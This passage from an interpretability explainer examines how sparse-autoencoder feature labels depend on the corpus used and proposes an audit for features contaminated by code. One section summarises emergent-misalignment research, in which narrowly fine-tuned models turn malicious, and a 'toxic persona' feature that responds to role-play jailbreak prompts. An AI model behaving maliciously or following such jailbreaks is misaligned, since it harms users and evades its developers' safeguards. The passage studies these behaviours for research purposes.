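This happens partly because each corpus covers only a narrow range of language. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the sentence vectors, and it told the four corpora apart with high accuracy. Quora questions occupy one region of BERT's internal space and novels another, so the furthest point along a given direction is in a different place for each.

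Pooling the corpora would often fail to fix this. When the researchers compared the top ten activations of a neuron in two corpora, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other. A pooled top ten would then come entirely from one corpus, and the labeller would not see the examples from the other that suggested a different meaning.

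This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The researchers suggest that they arise because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to fall in a cluster of sentences about one thing. To test this, they compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances was 0.026 when readers had found a pattern and 0.010 when they had not. The difference is statistically clear, but both numbers are low, so clustering may not be the whole explanation. Some of the reported patterns are also due to human error, as one annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

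Bolukbasi and colleagues use these findings to distinguish three ways a model might store a concept. A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. For example, moving along a direction for mathematics from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it only works in the region where one corpus lies. A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together in a cluster, and a direction that happens to end there will appear to represent mathematics.

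They looked for global and dataset-level concepts by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of pairs had one. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora, and in a few of those the word became more common in one corpus and less common in another.

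Even 1.9% is far more than chance would produce in four corpora at once, so some global directions exist. But the words with the most such trends were very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "that". Most of the regularities found in one corpus did not hold in the other three. If the same were true of a feature labelled from forum posts, the label could be accurate there but useless for source code.

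### The same problem with images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found something similar in a network that recognises scenes in photographs. They labelled its neurons with NetDissect, a method that uses images in which people have already outlined and named the objects. The method finds the parts of each image where a neuron is strongly active and names the neuron after the object that best overlaps them. They labelled the neurons once using the ADE20k image collection and once using Pascal.

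Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly enough to get a label from both collections, 69 got very different labels, according to the full list in the supplement (the main text gives 60). One neuron was labeled "pool table" in ADE20k and "horse" in Pascal. Another was labeled "tent" in ADE20k and "bus" in Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether these neurons respond to both concepts. Only seven of the 69 overlapped with both by more than the usual threshold, so they concluded that neurons with several meanings are not the explanation. The check is weaker than it looks, because ADE20k seems to call a bus an "autobus" and an aeroplane a "plane". Among the 69, every neuron labelled "bus" or "airplane" using Pascal scored exactly zero for that word in ADE20k, and some of those zeros probably reflect the dataset's vocabulary rather than the neuron.

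The researchers also learned two directions for each of 32 concepts, such as "car" or "water", one from each collection. Both directions usually detected the concept well, but they were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). So a direction still depends on the data even when it is learned for a known concept instead of being named afterwards.

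### Do SAE features escape the problem?

There are decent reasons to expect SAE features to do better than BERT's neurons. A neuron has some value on every sentence, so even a corpus with nothing relevant has ten sentences that rank highest. An SAE feature is off most of the time, so it may hardly be active in a corpus that lacks the concept. A short list of weak activations is then a useful warning, provided that the person labeling the feature checks their strengths. SAE directions are also learned in training, which makes them more likely to be meaningful than random ones.

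Neither advantage helps with a feature that really is active on two kinds of text. For the merged feature from the 3-4-5 example, the label would depend on where the passages came from:

| Corpus | Strongest passages | Activation | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | People admitting uncertainty | 1.8 | Admitting uncertainty |
| Code with no such comments | Ordinary lines of code | 3.2 | Source code |
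| A mixture of everything | Comments admitting uncertainty | 5 | Uncertainty in code comments |

All three labels correctly describe the lists they are based on, so only someone who saw at least two of the lists would suspect a problem.

A feature can also seem dead only because the inputs tested don't activate it. Liu and colleagues fed a Gemma model nearly its whole vocabulary, one token at a time, and found a feature in layer 18 that none of the 255,994 tokens activated. When they put the word "Despite" before each token, 39 of the tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless".

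Liu and colleagues also report a more encouraging result. They ran their labelling agent, a language model that revises its own labels, twice on each of 100 features, starting once from Neuronpedia's corpus examples and once from the vocabulary scan. They scored each label by having a language model write texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not. The final labels scored 91.4% from the corpus examples and 88.5% from the scan, so two very different sources of evidence led to labels of similar quality. However, both labels for a feature could score well while describing different parts of what activates it. The test can also miss activations unrelated to the label, because the texts that should not activate the feature are close in meaning to the label. For example, the label "uncertainty" could score well for a feature that is also active on semicolons, because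 the language model would have no reason to include semicolons in those texts.

### Persona features on web pages and in chat

Research on emergent misalignment provides a more direct comparison. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts to behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4o and identified the ten features that most strongly controlled this behaviour. They collected top activations separately from WebText, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and published both lists for four of the features.

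They labelled the strongest feature "toxic persona". On web pages, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious people. The published passages include two wartime airmen joking about shooting at mansions and a report on an award for sexist remarks. In the chat data, it is most active on passages that users have flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its rules. One jailbreak describes a career counsellor who gives advice without regard to ethics or law.

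Someone who saw only the web list might have labeled the feature "offensive quotations", and someone who saw only the chat list might have chosen "jailbreak prompts". "Toxic persona" covers both, and Wang and colleagues tested it further within the chat domain. Using 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, they measured how well the feature's peak activation picked out jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The score was 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other kinds of jailbreak, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature generally responds more strongly to role-play jailbreaks than to other kinds, so the word "persona" seems justified.

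The two lists match less well for a feature labelled "sarcastic advice". The web passages are long pieces of mock advice, such as a yoga lesson with instructions to crash to the mat, or a guide to fostering a hostile workplace. In two of the chat passages, the chatbot follows an instruction to give the opposite of a good answer. It describes a bad password in one and, in Spanish, poor sexual technique in the other. Neither is noticeably sarcastic. "The reverse of good advice" would fit both lists better, but someone who had read only the web pages would have had little reason to choose that label.

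For the feature labelled "sarcasm/satire", the web and chat lists agree closely. The web passages describe people being sarcastic, and the chat passages are requests for sarcastic articles. But passages in both lists contain the word "sarcastic", so comparing them cannot show whether the feature responds to the word or to the tone.

It is easy to read too much into a list of passages like these. Wang and colleagues note that many of the ten features stay active over long stretches of text, and that the tokens with the highest activation often have no obvious connection to the concept. The labeller therefore has to guess which aspect of a whole paragraph matters. For at least the toxic persona feature, the researchers also changed the model along with the corpus, using the base model for the web pages and the chat-tuned model for the conversations. Galichin and colleagues found with other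 models that tuning alone can change which features are active.

A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the interpretation based on web text is not specific to WebText. Researchers traced features that control misalignment in four open models to a million web documents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These persona results concern web pages and chat, and neither study separated out source code, so they don't show whether a "toxic persona" feature is also active on, say, stack traces.

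### Running features over text sorted by domain

To learn about code directly, one can sort texts by domain before running them through the model. A small experiment called *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* did this with GPT-2 Small and existing SAEs for four of its layers. It is an exploratory piece by its own description, and the forum LessWrong rejected it automatically under a rule against work that relies on language models, so it deserves little weight by itself. The experiment used 70 artificial texts, ten in each of seven categories, including mathematics, Python, web addresses and casual conversation. Each feature got a score for each category:

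$$\text{score} = n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of texts in the category on which the feature's activation exceeded 5, and $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of such texts in the other six categories. Any feature with a positive score counted as a specialist, and every category had at least one specialist in every layer.

That standard is lenient. A feature active on all ten mathematics texts and four Python texts scores 6, the same as a feature active on six mathematics texts and nothing else, though only the first might be contaminated by code. The specialists for conversation, formal writing, foreign languages and web addresses scored only 1 or 2.

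Looking at individual tokens was more useful. The "mathematics" feature was active on operators such as + and = in any context, including Python code that contained arithmetic. The "Python" feature was active on brackets, on the "):" that ends the first line of a function, and on keywords such as "for", so it was also active on formulas with parentheses. The first feature is contaminated by code only if we label it "mathematics" rather than "arithmetic operators". Sorting texts by domain had encouraged the wrong labels, because a score for "mathematics" can only suggest that label.

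Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) ran a larger version of the exercise on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*. They generated about 79,000 tokens of text from templates in 13 styles, including Python, JavaScript, shell commands, JSON, e-mail headers, social-media posts and four foreign languages. For each of 2,048 features, they recorded which tokens often appeared near its stronger activations and which of those tokens appeared together. They grouped features with similar networks of tokens into ten clusters.

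Punctuation, digits and other symbols dominated nine of the ten clusters. About three-quarters of the features had mostly symbols among their characteristic tokens, even though the SAE was trained on ordinary web text. Much of the test corpus was code, addresses and formulas, and the method counts tokens within a window around an activation, so a feature active on a word in a line of JSON also picks up the brackets around it. As with BERT, the result reflects the corpus more than the features, and it does not show that three-quarters of them represent punctuation.

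Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues also generated 600 Python snippets and counted 23,591 of the SAE's 24,576 features (96%) as active on them. Because nearly every feature is active on some code, such activity alone is not evidence of contamination. Judging contamination requires knowing how much of a feature's activation comes from code and how strong that activation is, which the researchers did not report.

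They report that the clusters from the Python text agreed almost perfectly with the original ones, with a score of 0.944 out of 1. High agreement was almost guaranteed, because they reused the similarities between features calculated from the mixed corpus. They only dropped the 18 features that did not pass their activity filter on the Python text and grouped the remaining 2,030 again. The score therefore shows that removing 18 features makes little difference to the clusters, and it is little evidence that features keep their meaning when the corpus changes to code.

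### The same features on code and on prose

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) displayed several features on real code and prose side by side. They studied the roles that variables play in a program, such as stepping through a list or keeping the best value found so far. For each of eleven roles, they chose the feature in Google's Gemma 3 4B that best predicted it, then compared the feature's activity on code with prose examples and a label from Neuronpedia.

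One feature, labelled "highest or lowest extremes", was active on a loop that searches a list for its minimum and on a sentence about finding "the lowest fares". This looks like a shared concept, since both concern the smallest of several numbers.

Another feature had the label "training data, passwords, dates, books", which doesn't identify a clear concept. It was active on code that squares two numbers, adds them and takes the square root, and on a recipe instruction to combine beans with garlic and cilantro. The feature could represent combining ingredients, or it could equally have several unrelated meanings, since a reader who tries hard enough can find a connection between any two passages. Two examples are not enough to decide between these interpretations, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had the same problem with their annotators.

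Some of the prose in these displays is also very close to code. The feature labelled "boolean data types" was active on code that sets a variable to true or false. Its prose example was "A boolean indicating whether a downloaded file still exists", which reads like software documentation. A feature active on both might represent a concept that spans code and English, or it might just respond to programming in any form.

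Vasson and colleagues picked the 41 code snippets by hand, and they describe the displays as evidence that the features are active in these contexts, not as evidence of how often they are active. The "boolean" feature separated code with a one-way flag, a variable that switches at most once between two values, from similar code without one, with a score of 0.949 where 0.5 is chance. But when the researchers compared the original code with edited versions in which the variable no longer played that role, the score fell to 0.354, meaning the feature tended to be more active on the edited versions. For the feature about extremes, the score fell from 0.848 to 0.474. Small edits like these can rule out an interpretation that a comparison of examples supported, because they change one property and keep the rest of the text nearly the same.

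### What to make of two lists that disagree

If a feature's top activations suggest "uncertainty" in forum posts and "semicolons" in code, the label "uncertainty" applies only to forum posts and is unreliable for code. A corpus-specific label is still enough for many purposes, such as when a company monitors only chat and its label works there. Public labels would be more useful if they included the corpus they were based on, as in "jailbreak prompts, in chatbot conversations".

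Explaining why the lists disagree is harder. The feature may be contaminated, or it may represent a broader concept of which each corpus contains one part, as seems true of the toxic persona feature. The concept may also be missing from one corpus, leaving that corpus's list with only weak activations that mean very little. Activation strengths help identify this last case. If the feature reaches 40 on forum posts and never more than 2 on code, the code list probably isn't worth interpreting. Distinguishing contamination from a broader concept requires a fuller audit of the activations, including the weaker ones.

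Agreement between two lists is evidence only about the two corpora they came from. The persona lists came from web pages and chat, so a third list from a code repository could look quite different. Two lists can also agree because their corpora overlap. For example, collections of web pages and chatbot conversations both contain some code.

Even complete lists from every domain could not show which interpretation of the feature matches how the model uses it. Later parts of the model might use the feature when it is active on prose and ignore it on code, or the reverse, and the lists would be identical in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires an intervention such as steering, which Wang and colleagues tried on GPT-4o with the persona features.

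## How to detect contamination from a feature's activations

Someone has to read and count the passages that activate a feature to tell whether it is contaminated or represents a broader concept that covers both prose and code. The audit below requires the model, its SAE and a corpus with known sources. It combines techniques that researchers developed for other purposes, mostly checking labels.

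1. Record the source of every passage, down to the file or web page.
2. Run the corpus through the model and collect the feature's top activations.
3. Sort each passage by domain, and by whether the text up to the active token expresses the labelled concept.
4. Compare each domain's share of the list with its share of the corpus.
5. Repeat the sorting on random samples from lower activation bands, and weight the results by activation.
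6. Write new passages that combine concept and domain in every way, and measure the feature on them.

A passage's source is only a first guess at its domain, since GitHub also contains prose and Stack Exchange also contains code. Classifying each passage by its content, and using the source as a check, is therefore more reliable.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used source records for a quick check of this kind. They studied neurons, not SAE features, in GPT-2 and Pythia models, choosing neurons that promote a particular next word. For each neuron, they took the 20 most activating of 10,000 prompts from the Pile and counted how many of the Pile's component datasets those 20 came from. They reasoned that a set from just one dataset could be a sign of the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Of 50 sets of prompts, none came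 from a single dataset, 37 came from three to five, and one came from nine.

This count is easy to compute but coarse. A list with 19 passages from GitHub and one from Wikipedia has two sources, the same as a list with ten of each. A list split between GitHub and Stack Exchange also has two sources, though every passage might be code.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose another invented feature also has the label "admitting uncertainty", and 10% of the corpus is code. Someone sorts its 20 top activations:

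| Domain | Expresses the concept | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Prose | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Code supplies 70% of the list and 10% of the corpus, a sevenfold excess. To see how far a share based on 20 passages might be off, one can use the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus":

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

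Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of passages, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.7$ and $n = 20$, the interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the excess is between about fivefold and eightfold. Chance is an implausible explanation, because if the feature's activation did not depend on domain, a list of 20 would include 14 or more code passages about twice in ten billion tries.

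Five of the 14 code passages do express uncertainty, so the excess does not measure contamination. Only the other nine are contamination, which is 45% of the 20 passages, with an interval from 26% to 66%.

A much larger excess can be harmless. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Arabic script in their small model. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. A feature with that label should show such an excess, which is more than 600-fold. Conversely, if two of the 20 passages were code, there would be no excess, but both could still be contamination. The comparison with the corpus is useful mainly for deciding which domain to read most carefully.

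### What 20 passages cannot settle

An interval from 26% to 66% is too wide to distinguish a feature with a moderate fault from one that responds mostly to irrelevant code. Narrowing it to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 380 passages. Finding no contaminated passages among 20 isn't conclusive either, because the upper end of the Wilson interval is still 16%.

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes independent random draws. The top-activating passages are selected for their strength, so at best the interval applies to other passages that activate the feature about as strongly. The passages may also not be independent, because programmers copy code. If all nine contaminated passages contain the same licence header, they are closer to one observation than to nine. Allowing at most one passage per repository and removing near-duplicates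 reduces this problem.

Sorting the passages is another source of error. If a second reader decided that two of the nine passages did express uncertainty (say, comments reading "TODO: check this"), contamination would fall from 45% to 35%. It makes sense for two people to sort the list separately and report how often they disagree.

Whatever the readers decide, the count cannot show which property of code activates the feature, because code passages differ from forum posts in punctuation, layout, vocabulary and topic all at once. The feature might be responding to the `#` that opens a comment, or to short sentences without a subject, which people write in both code comments and text messages.

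### Activation bands

Top activations also reveal nothing about the weaker ones, which are usually far more numerous. Bricken and colleagues warned that many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one if you look just at the strongest examples. They therefore divided the activation range of each neuron or feature, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal bands and sampled examples from each. One of the researchers rated 412 bands from 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

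Stronger activation bands matched the interpretations better than weaker ones, as in Templeton and colleagues' later test. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's direction might be at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would make the feature behave inconsistently at low activations. The hedging that Chanin and colleagues found, in which a feature tilts towards something that occurs alongside its main concept, should have the same effect.

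Arabic script made up only 25% of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic feature, but 98% of those with an activation above 5. The overall figure is 81% if every active token counts equally. Bricken and colleagues also weighted tokens by activation, and found that most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic. Weighting is better if strong activations affect the model more than weak ones. The researchers had a good argument for this in their one-layer model, but they concede that there is no conclusive argument for larger models.

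The right weighting also depends on how the feature is used. If a company raised an alert whenever the Arabic feature was active at all, 19% of the alerted tokens would not be Arabic. Most of those tokens activate the feature only weakly, but they would still trigger alerts.

To estimate contamination over the whole range, the auditor can sample each band at random and combine the results:

$$\hat C = \sum_b W_b \, \frac{k_b}{n_b}$$

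Here $W_b$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls in band $b$, $n_b$ is the number of passages sampled from the band, and $k_b$ is the number from the suspect domain that do not express the concept. The formula treats activations within a band as equal, which is rough for the lowest band. For the invented feature, the figures might be:

| Band, as a percentage of the maximum | Share of total activation | Contaminated passages |
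|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 10% | 9 of 20 |
| 50–75% | 20% | 6 of 20 |
| 25–50% | 30% | 4 of 20 |
| 0–25% | 40% | 5 of 20 |

The estimate is 26.5%, plus or minus about ten percentage points, so the top activations overstated the contamination. They could just as easily have hidden it, as happens when uncertain prose activates a merged feature more strongly than bare code does.

Later studies mostly use deciles, each containing a tenth of the activations. If most activations are weak, most deciles cover weak ones, and the top decile may contain the entire upper half of the range. Sampling from evenly spaced bands of activation strength guarantees that middling activations are included. Either scheme can give a fair overall estimate with suitable weights.

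The corpus needs enough text that activates the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large open text collection, through Gemma 2 9B. Of the 131,000 features in one SAE, an average of 15% per layer never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a closer match to the SAE's training data, the figures were 1% and 15%.

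For large samples, a rule such as a program that recognises code can replace the reader in step 3, but the rule may be inaccurate. Bricken and colleagues used rules for several features. Their rule for DNA accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In a grid of random examples, nearly every disagreement between the rule and the DNA feature was an error in the rule, for example where a space separated two groups of letters. Their rule for base64, a way of writing data as apparently random characters, was too broad and accepted other kinds of string. The correlation between rule and feature was only 0.38, even though the feature was quite specific to base64. A rule for code could also be too narrow or too broad, so someone should at least read a sample of the cases where the rule and the feature disagree.

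### New passages that cross concept and domain

An existing corpus rarely provides fair comparisons. Forum posts that admit uncertainty differ from ordinary code in both concept and domain, so a difference in activation could be due to either. The last step of the audit separates them with passages written for the purpose:

| | Admits uncertainty | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "I'm not sure why the engine stalls." | "The engine stalls because a valve sticks." |
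| Code comment | `# not sure why this loop stalls` | `# this loop stalls because the queue is full` |

One passage of each kind is not enough. A more convincing test would use perhaps 25 of each, similar in length and covering several programming languages and subjects. It should also include the same sentence as ordinary prose and as a code comment, with only a `#` and a line of code added, to show whether the setting alone changes the feature's activation.

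The pattern across the four cells then separates explanations that a list of top activations can confuse:

| What the feature represents | Uncertain prose | Other prose | Uncertain comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, as a shared concept | High | Near zero | High | Near zero |
| Uncertainty, contaminated by code | High | Near zero | High | Clearly above zero |
| Code comments of any kind | Near zero | Near zero | High | High |
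| Uncertainty in code comments only | Near zero | Near zero | High | Near zero |
| Uncertainty in prose only | High | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

The last row shows what to expect if a separate feature has absorbed uncertainty in comments. In that case there is no contamination, so the earlier steps of the audit would find nothing wrong.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a partial test of this sort in *SAGE*, on a feature from layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B. Its Neuronpedia label described multithreading synchronization, the methods that stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The feature was active on the locking constructs of Python, C++ and Java, but stayed at its baseline on "He turned the lock on the door" and on "Sherlock". So it responds to something about locks in code and not to the word itself, and since the label is about code, the high domain share is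 harmless. A complete test would also include prose about thread locks, perhaps from a textbook, and code unrelated to them.

Crossed tests use artificial passages, and a feature may need more context than a single sentence provides. If its activations are near zero in all four cells, the test has failed and does not show that the feature is uncontaminated. Crossed tests also cannot measure how common each case is in real text, so the corpus count is still needed.

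### How researchers score labels

Researchers usually check labels automatically, but a high score may not remove the need for an audit. Paulo and colleagues compared several scoring methods. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. In detection, the model predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

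Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $590 with detection, about $680 with fuzzing, and about $3,600 with the cheaper version of simulation. When people rated 81 labels against passages, fuzzing scores had the highest correlation with their ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Each method tests whether the label predicts activations, and a contaminated feature can still score well. Suppose a scorer applies the label "admitting uncertainty" perfectly to 100 passages that activate the invented feature and 100 random passages that don't. If 45 of the activating passages are contamination and none of the inactive passages admits uncertainty, the scorer misclassifies those 45 as inactive and gets the other 155 right, for a score of 77.5%. In one of Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 74% with passages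 from RedPajama-v2 and 76% with passages from the Pile. A feature that is almost half contaminated would therefore score slightly above both medians.

A vaguer label, such as "uncertainty and technical language", can score even higher if the scorer accepts any passage that contains code. The scorer accepts all 100 activating passages and wrongly accepts only the ten or so random passages that are code, for a score of 95%. If we replace the 100 random passages with 100 code passages that do not activate the feature, the scorer accepts all of those too, and the score for the same feature and label falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

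Something like this seems to have happened with a real feature in Paulo and colleagues' study. Its label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer saw either marked web addresses or marked text that was mostly something else, so it only had to recognise a web address. In simulation, it had to work out which parts of the address mattered.

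Another of their features had the opposite fault, a label that left out the context. The label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, and it scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognize correctly marked verbs but could not predict which sentences would activate the feature. Both activating sentences that the researchers quote are about software. One mentions Magento, a program for running online shops, and the other mentions "technically correct syntax". The missing context may have been technical writing, though two sentences are weak evidence. A large gap between fuzzing and detection scores is still an easy way to pick out features whose domain shares should be checked.

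Researchers have known since at least 2024 that random negative examples are too easy. EleutherAI called them a weak test of whether a label is precise, and proposed taking negatives from passages that activate a "neighbour", a feature with a similar direction. It put its results with neighbours in an appendix because the method did not properly account for features that are active together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each feature on up to 50 passages that activate it, spread across four activation bands, and on passages that don't, of which 50 are random and up to 50 activate a neighbour.

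Choosing negatives from neighbouring features is an improvement, but those negatives may not come from the right domain. The nearest neighbour of an uncertainty feature might be a feature for hesitation in conversation, so the negatives could all be prose. For contamination by code, the negatives should be code passages that do not activate the feature.

Better negatives would not change the 77.5% score of the precise label, "admitting uncertainty", because the scorer already rejects ordinary code. Reporting the score on activating passages separately for each domain would expose the fault. With the proportions from the worked example, the scorer would accept every activating prose passage but only five of every 14 activating code passages, or 36%. This takes no extra work if the sources are on record.

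### How the choice of examples changes a label

Showing the labeller weaker activations can also improve its labels, but not always. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top activations were narrower and lost accuracy faster in the lower deciles. One such label described a feature as "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. A label based on the whole range added words such as "buffs" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, top activations produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range produced a muddled label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

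The longer buffer label scores better because it lists the impurities along with the concept, but the feature is as mixed as before.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), another labelling method, filters features using a judging model instructed to reject any feature whose most active words have unrelated meanings or functions, even when the surrounding passages look similar. The judge can accept a list of terms as a label only if the terms describe a single property. It should therefore reject a feature that is active on "not sure" and on semicolons, if the examples include both.

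A label can also score highly and still fail completely on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on newly generated passages that should activate them. In one experiment, eight features had label scores above 0.9, yet none of the new passages activated them. For three of the eight, this may be because the key words came at the very start of the passage. The result concerns labels in general, not code, and the failure is the reverse of contamination because the feature stays inactive on text that matches its label.

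### Newer methods

Several newer methods improve on labeling a feature once from a list of passages. None of them checks specifically for contamination by code, and those that run new text through the model would catch it only if that text included code without the labeled concept.

SAGE is the closest method to an audit. A language model reads a feature's ten strongest passages and proposes four hypotheses about what activates it. It then writes test passages, runs them through the model being studied, and accepts, rejects or revises each hypothesis based on the measured activations. Han and colleagues tested SAGE on ten random features in each of four layers of three models. They used GPT-5 for every role in SAGE and to write the Neuronpedia-style labels they compared it with.

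One measure of a label is how often text written from it activates the feature to at least half of the maximum in the feature's top ten passages. SAGE's labels did better than the other labels in all 12 layers. The rate rose from 75% to 97% in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B and from 12% to 67% in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 12% to 23% in layer 11 of Qwen3-4B. The improvement in predicting activations on existing text was smaller, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 for SAGE and 0.52 to 0.70 for the other labels.

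SAGE's main measure would not reveal contamination, since text that admits uncertainty does activate a contaminated uncertainty feature. But SAGE's instructions also require at least one negative control, a hypothesis about what should *not* activate the feature. If the language model happened to choose an ordinary code comment as the control, it would find the contamination. A small change to the instructions, requiring one control from each domain, would ensure that code is always tested. SAGE would still base its first hypotheses on ten top activations, so it might never test for contamination that appears only in the lower bands.

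*SAEExplainer* trains a model to write labels directly from a feature's direction. The model proposes several labels for a feature, another model writes texts to fit each label, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. Training then favours labels whose texts strongly activate the feature over labels that are merely plausible. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, texts written from the resulting labels activated the feature 46% of the time, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

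The Dart feature's public label was about web development, but text written from that label did not activate it. A sentence about Dart, written from the new label, produced an activation of 135.54, well above the maximum of 80.589 recorded on Neuronpedia. The public label correctly identified the domain as code but got the subject wrong, so a check of domain shares alone would have missed the error.

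SAEExplainer would probably miss contamination by code, because it rewards a label when texts written from that label activate the feature, and doesn't penalize the label when other texts also activate the feature.

### Scoring without a label

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, test features without using labels. In their main test, a person or a language model sees five passages, four of which activate the feature to a similar degree, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 105 features from a small model, people chose correctly 64% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the highest activation deciles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83.

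In intruder detection, a reader tries to pick out the one passage among five that doesn't activate the feature. This requires no label, so a bad label can't make a good feature look bad. But the intruder is a passage that activates some other feature, and it may come from a different domain than the other four. If 70% of a feature's strongest passages contain code, all four activating passages will contain code about 24% of the time. If 90% of intruders are prose, a reader could then find the intruder in about 22% of trials by picking the only passage without code. When the four activating passages are a mixture of code and prose, the task is harder and the score falls. A contaminated feature could therefore have a high, middling or low score, depending on the mixture. Choosing one of the activating passages at random and drawing the intruder from the same domain would remove most of this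 shortcut.

A variation on the test is more useful for finding bands that differ. All five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. If a feature detected only one thing, weak and strong examples would look alike and the odd one out would be hard to find. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four passages came from the top decile and one from the bottom. So many features' weak activations differ visibly from their strong ones. The weak activations might be milder versions of the same concept or something else, such as code. The score can't distinguish these cases, but it can help identify features whose lower bands are worth reading.

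### Labels from data that people have already tagged

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do not ask a language model to write labels. They use posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users have tagged each post with its topics, and look for the tag that best matches each feature. A feature counts as present in a post if it is active on more than a certain fraction of the tokens. The match between a feature and a tag is then

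$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of posts with both the feature and the tag, $FP$ the number with only the feature, and $FN$ the number with only the tag. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a post that activates the feature without having the tag counts ten times as much as a tagged post that doesn't activate it. The researchers ignore tags with fewer than 50 posts, because the score is too erratic for them, and keep the 50 best matches that also pass a test of the feature's effect on the output.

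Of all these methods, this one penalises contamination most directly, because every activation on an unrelated post lowers the score. However, it only penalises activations on text in the dataset. The forums cover subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports, and only the computer science forum is likely to contain much code. A feature that matches the tag "baseball" perfectly on the sports forum could also activate on much of the code on GitHub without lowering its score. Adding untagged code files to the dataset as negative examples would penalise these activations too, and would take little effort.

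The method also works only for concepts that people have tagged. Stack Exchange users tag posts by topic, and nobody tags a post "admitting uncertainty". For a concept like that, someone would have to tag a few hundred code comments by hand, which is roughly as much reading as the audit requires. Users also leave out minor topics, so a post about applying for a PhD in Europe may have no Europe tag, and a Europe feature that is correctly active on it would be counted as wrong.

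## Case reports: features that respond to surface form, and features that really span code and prose

The most direct evidence of contamination by code would be a feature labelled as a mental state or a kind of behaviour, such as "admitting uncertainty", whose top activations were mostly in code comments or documentation. There appears to be no published report of one. This doesn't show that such features are rare, because researchers seldom publish the domain of each top activation, and nobody seems to have searched a public dictionary for them systematically.

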